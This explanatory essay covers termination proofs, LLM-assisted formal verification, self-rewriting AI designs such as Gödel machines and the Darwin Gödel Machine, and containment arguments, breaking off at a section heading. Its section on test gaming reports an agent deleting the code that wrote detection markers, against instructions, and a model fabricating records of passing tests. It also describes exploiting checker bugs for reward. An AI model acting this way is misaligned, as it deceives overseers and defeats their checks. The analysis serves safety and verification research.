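Finding a ranking function can be hard even if checking it takes one line of algebra. Take the earlier loop that adds y to x and then lowers y by 1, as long as x is positive. It has no linear ranking function, but Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, give a quadratic one:

m = (y + 1)² + 2x.

After one pass, m becomes y² + 2(x + y), which is exactly 1 less. Since m is also positive whenever x is positive, the loop must end. Starting from x = 1 and y = 3, m falls from 18 to 10 over the eight passes.

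This difference in difficulty suits language models. In the *guess-and-check* method, a model proposes a proof and a sound tool checks it. Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* that soundness then depends only on the checker. The same was true of the busy beaver proofs that models wrote in Rocq.

Kamath and colleagues tried this on 281 C programs, each with a single loop. GPT-4 with a basic prompt found a valid proof for 49 of them. Their tool, Loopy, gave GPT-4 more detailed instructions and discarded the useless parts of each guess, which raised the number to 181. Ultimate Automizer, which doesn't use a language model, proved termination for 236. Together the two tools proved termination for 255, including 19 programs that Ultimate Automizer missed.

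Newer models do much better. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, found that 93 of those 281 programs were duplicates. When they ran Loopy with a 2026 DeepSeek model on the remaining 188, it proved 164. Their own tool, RAINFALL, asks a model to add lines to the program that record the ranking function's value before and after each pass, along with assertions about how it changes. RAINFALL then makes three checks:

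1. It compares the new program with the original, in case the model has changed what the program does.
2. It checks that the assertions cover everything a termination proof needs, including that the value falls.
3. It uses Ultimate Automizer to prove that no run can violate an assertion.

If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to five times. Li and colleagues describe a loop that subtracts y from x and adds 1 to y while x is positive. A model may propose a ranking function with two phases, in which −y decreases until it is negative and then x − 2 decreases. The checker returns the counterexample x = 1, y = 1, for which x − 2 is already negative although the loop will run once more. Replacing x − 2 with x repairs the proof.

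Li and colleagues tested the tools on two collections with 358 terminating programs in total, some of which occur in both.

| Tool | Programs proved, out of 358 |
|---|---|
| RAINFALL, with DeepSeek | 333 |
| Loopy, with DeepSeek | 314 |
| PROTON | 311 |
| Ultimate Automizer | 283 |
| AProVE | 282 |

RAINFALL proved termination for 50 more programs than Ultimate Automizer, although it relies on Ultimate Automizer for its final check. In those cases, Ultimate Automizer lacked a good guess. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved termination for 346 programs. On one of the two collections, which has 170 programs, RAINFALL proved 163 with GPT-5.5, 161 with DeepSeek and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7. The choice of model made little difference, perhaps because few programs were left unsolved. All the programs are small and have one loop, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a large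 system.

### Guessing a number of passes

LIFT, the tool presented in *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* (ICML 2026), uses a language model to estimate the largest number of passes that a loop can make. The estimate need not be exact and may be far too high. A checker can test it by adding a counter to the loop and proving that the counter never exceeds the estimate, which is a safety property. LIFT proved that 152 of 171 public programs terminate. Li and colleagues removed one program because it does not terminate and reran LIFT on the other 170 with DeepSeek and at most six queries per program. It proved that 140 of them terminate.

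No estimate of this kind works for the earlier loop with steps P and Q, because its starting values put no limit on the number of passes.

### Splitting a problem into parts

Medley and Manolios used ACL2s, a proof assistant that accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates. A language model proposes a *measure*, a ranking function for recursive calls. One of their test functions calls itself with 3a and 2b as long as a is positive and less than b. Both numbers grow, but the ratio b/a shrinks by a third each time. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b found the measure 3b/a, rounded down. This works because 3b/a is greater than 3 whenever the function calls itself, so shrinking by a third lowers it by more than 1. The model found a valid measure for this function in only two of 20 attempts.

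To avoid problems the model might have memorised, Medley and Manolios made new ones by joining two functions with a switch that selects which one runs. Adding the measures for the two parts gives a measure for the joined function. The model often failed to prove that the joined function terminates even when it could do so for each part separately, and explaining the construction in the prompt made little difference.

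Medley and Manolios used ACL2s to break each function into simple loops because it does this well. The language model proposes a measure for each loop ACL2s can't handle, and ACL2s assembles the complete proof. This solved 39% more problems than the model alone and more than three times as many as ACL2s's built-in analysis.

### Making the author supply the proof

The owner of the server doesn't have to look for a proof at all. George Necula introduced *proof-carrying code* in 1997, in which whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe to run. It works as follows:

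1. The owner publishes the rules that every program must follow.
2. The author sends a program together with a proof that it follows them.
3. The owner's checker works out from the program itself exactly what needs proving, and tests whether the proof establishes it.
4. The program runs only if the checker accepts the proof.

The owner need not know or trust the program's author. If someone alters the program on its way to the server, the statement to be proved usually changes too, so the old proof fails the check. If the altered program still passes, it still satisfies the rules. Necula's examples mainly concerned memory safety, but the rules can also require termination.

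If a program's author must supply a termination proof, undecidability becomes the author's problem rather than the owner's. Checking a proof takes a finite number of steps, but finding one may be impossible, and an author who can't find one has to write a different program. This is a reasonable demand to make of an AI system, which can write the ranking function along with the loop and try again with little effort if the checker rejects it.

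*Total languages* accept only programs that halt on every input. A simple one might allow only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start. More flexible ones also accept any recursion for which the programmer proves that some measure decreases with each call. Medley and Manolios note that Rocq, Agda and Lean, like ACL2, require logical definitions to terminate. This requirement helps keep the logic consistent. If it accepted a function defined by f(x) = f(x) + 1, which calls itself forever, anyone could subtract f(x) from both sides and prove that 0 = 1.

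### What a total language cannot express

Every total language rejects some programs that always halt. Suppose a checker can recognise the programs that a total language T accepts. We can then list the ones that take a whole number and return a whole number as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. An ordinary language can express a program d that takes a number n, runs pₙ on n and adds 1 to the result. Since every accepted program halts, d always halts too. But for every n, d and pₙ return different results on input n, so no program in T computes the same function as d.

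No one can therefore write an interpreter for T in T that takes programs as ordinary text. With such an interpreter, a program in T could run pₙ on n and add 1, and so compute d. In 2016, Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg wrote a self-interpreter for one total language by representing programs in a form that depends on their types. An interpreter that stops after a fixed number of steps is also possible.

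Even for functions that T can compute, its programs may have to be enormously longer, and Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that no computable function limits how much longer. To see why, let F be any fast-growing computable function and n a number. Let g be the function that runs every T-program of at most F(n) bits on its input and returns one more than the largest result.

- No T-program of at most F(n) bits computes g, because g gives a larger result than each of them on every input.
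- T can still compute g, because one very long T-program can contain all these programs and compare their results.
- In an ordinary language, g needs only an interpreter for T, instructions for computing F, and the number n. This takes c + 2 log₂ n bits, where c does not depend on n.

Suppose F(n) is 2^n, c is 100,000 bits and n is 1,000. The ordinary program takes about 12.5 kilobytes, while the shortest version in T takes more than 2^1,000 bits, more than anyone could ever store.

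Nobody needs g, and for most useful programs the drawback of a total language is the work of stating why each loop ends. A programmer can avoid most of that work by adding a counter that stops the program after 2^64 steps. A total language can accept the program with this counter, and the program behaves as before because reaching the limit would take 585 years at a billion steps a second. As with any timeout, showing that the program does its job takes a separate proof.

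### AI-written code with machine-checked proofs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested whether language models can write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny fills in much of a proof automatically, more than Lean does.

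These rates count a task as solved if any of the models solved it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists the best single model, GPT-5, at 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. These figures are from 2025, and the field is changing quickly. Bursuc and colleagues report that success on an older set of Dafny tasks rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

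Harder tests have since used whole projects instead of single functions. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, translated 43 real software projects into Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent solves a project only if it proves every specification, since any left unproved could conceal a bug. In August 2026, the best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects, and ten were not solved by any agent. Agents sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. On harder projects, though, their changes in one place often broke proofs elsewhere, and they tended to prove each specification separately instead of building results that many proofs could share.

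According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), several established benchmarks for formal reasoning are nearly saturated, and those for verified programs are small. The paper adds 2,045 Rust programs translated into Lean.

AI systems can now complete very large mathematical proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) says that dozens of agents took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

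The length of a proof is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was. But both projects started from a theorem that mathematicians had already stated precisely and proved on paper. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Software requirements may fill hundreds of pages, and often nobody has written them down.

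### Proving the wrong thing

A checker shows only that a program meets its formal specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method that generates programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no *postcondition*, a statement of what the result must be. Dafny had proved that these programs terminate and perform no illegal operations, but not that their answers are right.

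Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. This figure slightly understates the share with meaningful postconditions, because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report the results more than the method, which was not designed to prove that the answers are correct.

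A postcondition can also be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification says only that the result is at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification but gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires a postcondition tied to the specification, yet 11% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 15% failed on another. Weak specifications probably caused many of these failures, though faulty tests or translations could also be responsible.

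The log cleaner's specification has the same weakness, since an empty program meets it. If the owner adds that every log older than 30 days must be gone when the program ends, a program that deletes all the logs still passes. The owner also has to require that newer logs be kept, and may only think of this after losing some.

One can catch some of these mistakes by checking whether the specification allows outputs that are known to be wrong. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference program was faulty, which revealed several errors that people had missed when reviewing the tasks. Neither method finds a requirement that nobody thought of. If one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, the checker confirms only that the program meets that specification, so a person still has to read the specification.

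### Proofs that assume too much

Proof assistants let users add axioms, so an author can finish a proof at once by adding the statement to be proved as an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. Checking a submission therefore includes listing the axioms it uses.

Ye and colleagues accept only axioms on a fixed list. They also copy the agent's work into a fresh version of the project, so that the agent can't quietly change a definition or a specification. An agent could also exploit a Lean feature that lets a programmer attach a faster version of a function. The compiled program runs the faster version while the proof is about the original, and Lean does not check that the two agree. Ye and colleagues look for this with fixed rules and a language model, which might miss some cases.

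A proof also depends on a description of how the program runs. RAINFALL ignores integer overflow, so its certificates hold on a real machine only if no overflow occurs. In the Dafny work, the proofs are about the Dafny program, but the user runs its Python or Rust translation. Vempaty and colleagues report that 209 verified programs from one benchmark failed to compile to Python. Those failures were visible, but a translation that compiles and behaves differently from the Dafny program might go unnoticed.

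Hardware can break a proof's assumptions too. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, exploit how processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. A program might provably never read a secret outside its own data and still leak it, because the processor briefly does the forbidden read and leaves traces in its memory cache. The proof is correct for a processor that doesn't run guessed instructions early.

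Finally, the checker may contain a bug. Rocq's developers keep a public list of past bugs that would have let users prove false statements. A person writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit one. The risk is greater if training rewards a model for every proof the checker accepts, because exploiting a bug would earn the same reward as a real proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* notes that models trained to pass tests sometimes learn to exploit the testing software instead of solving the task. Running a proof through several checkers reduces this risk. According to Novaknown, six checkers accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

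## Systems that rewrite their own code

Unlike the programs discussed so far, some AI systems change their own code as they run, so a verdict on one version may not hold for the next. Their size is also harder to define, because the installed file may be a tiny part of the code that eventually runs.

### The size of a program that loads more code

Suppose the server's owner wants to change the log cleaner's rules without reinstalling it. The programmer replaces the cleaner with a 300-byte loader, which reads a file every night and runs whatever code it contains. The loader is shorter than the old cleaner, but it is a universal interpreter, so it can do anything any program on the server can do.

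The relevant size is that of the loader plus the longest file it accepts. For a 300-byte loader that accepts files of up to a megabyte, this is 8,002,400 bits rather than 2,400. The lower bound on the length of deciders therefore applies to about a megabyte of code. If the loader accepts files of any length, no verifier can always tell whether it halts. Input also adds up over time, so a loader that reads and keeps 1,000 bytes a night holds 365,000 bytes of input after a year.

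Unlike code it reads from outside, code that a program generates for itself contains no new information. Suppose a 300-byte program reads nothing, generates a gigabyte of code and runs it. Whether it halts depends only on the original 300 bytes, because anyone can regenerate the gigabyte from them. But a verifier that examines the generated code without knowing where it came from must analyse the whole gigabyte. A size limit should therefore cover everything the system may read and, if the verifier checks each new version separately, everything it may generate.

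*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) counts an agent's code, proof searcher and archive of earlier versions as part of the agent's state. Replaying a stored record adds no outside information, but new test results do, and an analysis has to account for where they come from.

AI coding agents resemble the loader. An agent's own code may be short, but it acts on replies from a language model, and a model with 35 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A short list of tools doesn't make the system small either, because, as Monperrus, who builds experimental coding agents, points out, an agent that starts with a single tool for making tools can acquire any set of tools.

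Turing's theorem still applies to a system that rewrites its own code. A fixed program can run any such system by storing the system's current code as data, so the whole series of rewrites is a single run of the fixed program.

A verifier of 100 kilobytes therefore cannot decide for every one-megabyte successor whether it halts. It can still check a proof supplied with a successor, whatever the successor's length, as in proof-carrying code. A system could control its own rewriting by accepting a new version only if it comes with a proof that passes this check.

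### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out a design of this kind in detail. A *Gödel machine* may replace any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the replacement is useful. It works as follows:

1. The initial program has two parts. One part does the machine's job, perhaps badly, and the other searches for proofs.
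2. The program contains axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, the rewards, the environment, and the program's own initial code. It also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability.
3. The searcher runs short programs that each write a proof and propose a rewrite.
4. It looks for a proof that switching to the rewrite at a certain time t gives higher expected utility than not switching at t. Utility is normally the sum of all rewards from then until the end of the machine's life.
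5. When it finds such a proof and there is still time before t, the machine switches.

The searcher gives more time to shorter proof-writing programs. If the programs are strings of bits, a program of length l gets 2^(i − l) steps in round i. In round 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. The number of steps doubles each round, so every program that can finish eventually gets enough time to do so.

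Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in the sense that switching to it is better than continuing to search, which might find a better rewrite later. Suppose rewrite A saves one hour of computing but removes the proof searcher, while another two hours of searching would find rewrite B, which saves ten hours. Waiting is then better than switching to A, so the theorem needed to adopt A is false, and the machine cannot prove it from true axioms.

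The result is optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. If the searcher never finds a proof, the machine keeps its first program, even if that program is bad.

### What a Gödel machine cannot promise

The main limit, which Schmidhuber acknowledges, is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. He argues that Rice's theorem does not restrict the machine to trivial improvements, because the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life deals with finitely many events. This answers the worry about undecidability, but a finite search can still take far too long. If the right proof-writing program has 1,000 bits, the search may need about 2^1,000 times as many steps as running that program alone.

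The proofs also depend on assumptions about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that a machine must assume probabilities for different environments before it can prove anything about them. Because these probabilities are arbitrary, it argues, the proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. The objection is convincing for claims about the environment but much less convincing for claims about the code, because a proof that two subroutines always return the same results needs no assumptions about the server's users.

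Higher utility also does not guarantee safety. If the log cleaner's utility function is the amount of free disk space, the machine may well prove that deleting everything would increase its utility.

### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher relies on its successor's future proofs. Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about them.

Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. In other words, T can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only when it can prove the statement anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

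1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Let T′ be T with the extra axiom "S is false".
2. T′ proves that T does not prove S, since otherwise S would be true.
3. If T does not prove S, then adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction. T′ can prove this too, so T′ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent. Therefore "S is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

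Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a tile. Suppose agent A runs a script only after proving in ZF that the script is harmless. A considers replacing itself with B, which follows the same rule but searches for proofs faster. A can prove that B will run only scripts that ZF proves harmless. To conclude that those scripts really are harmless, A needs the statement

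if ZF proves that x is harmless, then x is harmless

for every script x. Now let x be a script that plainly deletes a forbidden file. If ZF proved the statement for this x, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that x is harmless. ZF also proves that x is not harmless, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore A cannot approve B on these grounds, even though B is exactly as careful as A. This is the *Löbian obstacle*.

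The obstacle also complicates one of Schmidhuber's examples of an easy proof, in which the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they justify help, and the machine can't in general prove that rewrites justified by its own axioms will help. It might still approve the change for another reason, such as that a faster subroutine leaves more time for its actual job.

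### Reasoning about a more capable successor

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that an agent cannot predict every action of a successor smarter than itself. The agent therefore cannot use such predictions to avoid relying on the successor's proofs. It has to reason about the successor in abstract terms, which they call *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

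Abstract reasoning can still prove a great deal. A programmer can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves without being able to predict a single game. The proof is easy if the program checks each move against the rules before making it. Similarly, A could approve a successor that checks each file's location before deleting it. Soares and Fallenstein expect such methods to work for a military drone with fixed rules of engagement. They see a different problem with an AI general that runs a whole war, because nobody could list in advance the moves it should avoid.

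### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to make each successor's theory weaker. Let T₁ be ZF plus the assumption that whatever ZF proves harmless is harmless, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₂ can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses ZF. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* points out that the mathematics then gets weaker with each generation. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can make 100 such rewrites before it can no longer approve another.

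Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* avoids the drop by using the fact that a successor acts later than its creator. The agent's goal, such as "no harm within k steps", refers to an unspecified number of steps k, and the agent accepts its successor's proofs only with k − 1 in place of k. Every generation can use the same theory because k is unspecified in all of them. The drawback is that the proofs cover only some finite, unknown number of steps.

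Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a related method in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. Their software contains a formal model of HOL4's own logic and proves that the formulas provable in the model are true. Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof within the logic alone, so they also assume that a very large infinite set exists.

Letting agents trust their successors more freely can lead to a different failure, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose the agents must eventually press a button, and each generation may rely fully on the next one's proofs. The first proves that its successor will either press the button or make sure that a later generation does, so it does not press the button itself. Each successor reasons in the same way, and none of them ever presses it. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows in one formal model that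 naive designs run into either this paradox or the Löbian obstacle. The generations resemble a loop without a ranking function, since no quantity decreases from one to the next. With a deadline, the remaining time could serve as the ranking function.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of reasoning instead. Löb's theorem depends on three conditions:

- An agent that believes p, and believes that p implies q, also believes q.
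- An agent that believes p also believes that it believes p.
- An agent believes every theorem of its logic.

These conditions, combined with self-referential sentences, produce the obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief. The paper presents two logics that avoid it. Any such logic has to weaken one of the conditions or restrict self-reference, so the agent loses some inferences that would normally be valid.

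Another option is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their design. Soares and Fallenstein were more cautious in 2014, because many of the same obstacles had carried over to early probabilistic logics. Small risks also accumulate. If each approval independently has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 approvals is 63%.

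It is unclear how much of this matters for real systems. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper in which Fallenstein and Soares say real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but study proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning. In a reply published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher wrote that these systems need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. The obstacle is therefore a reason to study how agents come to trust each other, but weak evidence that any particular AI system will run into it.

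### Keeping the checker outside

If all the owner wants is for every version to follow fixed rules, the system never has to vouch for its own reasoning. The owner can put a checker and a specification where the changing part of the system cannot alter them, for example on a separate computer. Each rewrite then takes three steps:

1. The current version writes a successor and a proof that the successor meets the specification.
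2. The checker tests the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the checker's computer installs the successor. Otherwise the current version stays.

If the first version also had to pass the check, every version that runs meets the specification. This assumes that the axioms are sound, the checker has no bugs and the hardware works as described. The guarantee holds for any number of rewrites and for successors of any length, even if a successor is smarter than the version that wrote it.

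Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because no version has to prove that the checker's axioms are sound. The designers assume this once, from outside the system, like someone who uses ZF plus the assumption that ZF is sound. But the theory never has to get weaker, because the same checker checks every version.

The specification has to cover everything a successor might do with its input. Suppose it requires that the program never delete a file outside the log folder, whatever the input. A successor with an unrestricted code loader fails, because some code it could load would delete a file elsewhere. A successor that runs external code but checks every deletion first can pass, and the proof only has to cover the check.

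The cost of this design is that some useful changes become impossible:

- The system cannot improve the checker, even to make it faster or to fix a bug.
- It cannot adopt stronger axioms, so it has to reject a safe successor whose safety those axioms alone can prove.
- It cannot correct a specification that turns out to be wrong.
- It cannot install a successor that works well for reasons that nobody has managed to prove.

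People can make the first three changes from outside, but then the guarantee depends on their judgement. The design also doesn't ensure progress. The first version may run forever, and unless the specification covers performance, a successor may follow the rules but do its job worse than before.

The hardest part of verifying an AI agent built on a language model is writing the specification. "Never deletes a file outside the log folder" is easy to state formally, but "gives good advice" is not.

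### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Self-improving coding agents have mostly stopped requiring proof that a change to their code is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system instead tries each change on a benchmark.

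It starts from an archive with one agent, which consists of Python code around a language model. The model itself never changes. In each round, the system does the following:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
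4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were practical, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

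Zhang and colleagues also tested two variants of the system, one in which a fixed agent made all the changes and one without an archive. Both did worse than the full system. The archive helped because weaker agents sometimes led to useful changes. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

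The gains carried over to another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. But some of the measured improvement was specific to the tasks used for selection. The score rose by 24 percentage points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search and by 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

### Successors in 2026

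Later systems mostly change how the search chooses and edits agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its descendants' performance. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants tested so far. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on a comparison of several agents' attempts at the same task, whereas earlier systems used a single attempt.

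*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SWE-bench scores of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for a later system by Liu and colleagues, which uses a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Each score is based on 60 tasks, so chance alone shifts it by about six percentage points. The systems also used different language models, so the scores do not show which search method is better.

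Two other systems allow more of the process to change. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing agents and managing the archive are fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the procedure that produces new agents into the same editable program as the agent, so the system can also change how it makes future changes. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, changes its tools while working on a task. A benchmark can therefore test the original agent, but not the exact version that will exist halfway through a new task.

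### How an agent gamed its test

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one case it produced a record showing that six unit tests had passed, though none had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such records then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated the code as tested.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. They added code that wrote a marker whenever the agent used a tool. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. They scored each agent from 0 to 2, based on three tasks, and ran the system for 150 rounds.

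One agent scored 1.67 through legitimate improvements, such as removing invented tool results from its output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to its code, because it had deleted the code that wrote the markers the test looked for, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The researchers found this by reading the system's record of changes.

Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring functions from the agents and reported that cheating was more common when the functions were visible. But the scoring relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit. An outside checker needs evidence that the agents cannot alter, such as a log written by the computer that runs the tools. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a system with an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

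Their experiments did have outside protections. Each agent ran in an isolated environment with a strict time limit, so an agent stuck in an endless loop could not hold up the search.

### What passing tests guarantees

Tests can give a statistical guarantee. Suppose a version passes n tests chosen at random from the tasks it will face. If its failure rate across all those tasks were 3/n or higher, it would have at most about a 5% chance of passing every test. If it passes 200 such tests without a failure, the owner can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1.5%.

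Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence that a version is reliable when it was chosen from many. A version that fails on 1.5% of tasks has a 4.9% chance of passing 200 tests, so among 80 such versions, about four would pass by luck. To be 95% confident that none of the 80 passes by luck, the system's owner needs about 490 tests per version.

The problem is worse if the system can keep adjusting its code to the same tests. Program size then matters again. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so the owner can allow for every one of them. With n random tests, there is at least a 95% chance that every program of this size that passes them all has a failure rate below

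((k + 1) × ln 2 + 3) / n.

Guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% takes about 555,000 tests for programs of up to 8,000 bits, the size of the log cleaner. With no limit on size, this method gives no guarantee. *On The Statistical Limits Of Self-improving Agents* reaches a similar conclusion for systems that change how they learn. Such a system keeps guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of data only if there is a fixed limit on the *capacity* of the models it can reach, roughly the variety of patterns they can fit.

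Running new tests is a solution that takes less work. If the owner draws them at random after the version is final, 300 successes without a failure are enough to conclude with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, however long the program is. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that the AIDE² system keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Public benchmarks are less reliable for this purpose because models may have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues consider it likely that SWE-bench was in their models' training data.

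A low failure rate can still mean many failures. If a million servers each run a cleaner every night and it fails once in 10,000 runs, about 100 of them have a problem each night. A failure rate estimated from tests is also reliable only if future tasks resemble the tests. A version that deletes everything on 1 January 2030 would pass any number of tests before then, unless someone changed the clock. A proof that the cleaner never deletes a file outside the log folder would cover that date too.

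## Does undecidability rule out guarantees about AI?

A proof that the log cleaner never leaves the log folder covers every run. Some researchers argue that no such guarantee is possible for a very capable AI system, because predicting whether it will do harm is at least as hard as the halting problem. The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021).

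### From halting to harm

A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. Alfonseca and colleagues give it a program R, whose input D describes the state of the world, and let it act on the world according to R's output. They call the machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Their argument has three steps:

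1. A superintelligence can run any program on any input. Its programming language also includes at least one operation that harms humans and takes a finite time.
2. Containing it requires a procedure that always correctly answers whether running R on D will harm humans.
3. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem. Take any Turing machine T and input I, and write a program that runs T on I and then performs the harmful operation. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. The program therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I.

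They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle. Step 3 is correct. It repeats the earlier argument about a program that deletes a forbidden file just before it stops, but replaces the deletion with harm to humans. The first two steps are more doubtful.

In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy sort many impossibility theorems into five groups: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. They conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, but warn that some impossibility theorems are very specific or rest on hidden assumptions.

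### Must a superintelligence run arbitrary programs?

Within weeks, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers need to predict particular programs, whereas the theorem concerns arbitrary ones. Some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

This does not fully answer the argument, because Alfonseca and colleagues assume a universal machine, and no procedure can decide for every input whether even a single such machine halts.

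CSER's better reply to that assumption is that builders can design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary code. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper and pencil is in effect a universal machine. But people choose their calculations for a reason, and CSER expects a useful AI to run programs that are likely to finish and to help with its task.

Guarantees can be possible even for an AI that is able to run any program. Step 3 relies on T being harmless while it runs in isolation. In the same way, an AI that controls a building's heating could run any program in isolation for up to an hour, as long as a separate 20-line program accepts only settings between 15 and 25 degrees. Proving that the heating stays in this range only requires verifying those 20 lines and the isolation.

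Alfonseca and colleagues answer that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas society needs superintelligence for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. No theorem supports this claim about which systems would be useful, but it is plausible for some tasks. For example, nobody can write down a range of acceptable answers to the question of how to stop an epidemic.

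### Predicting harm and preventing it

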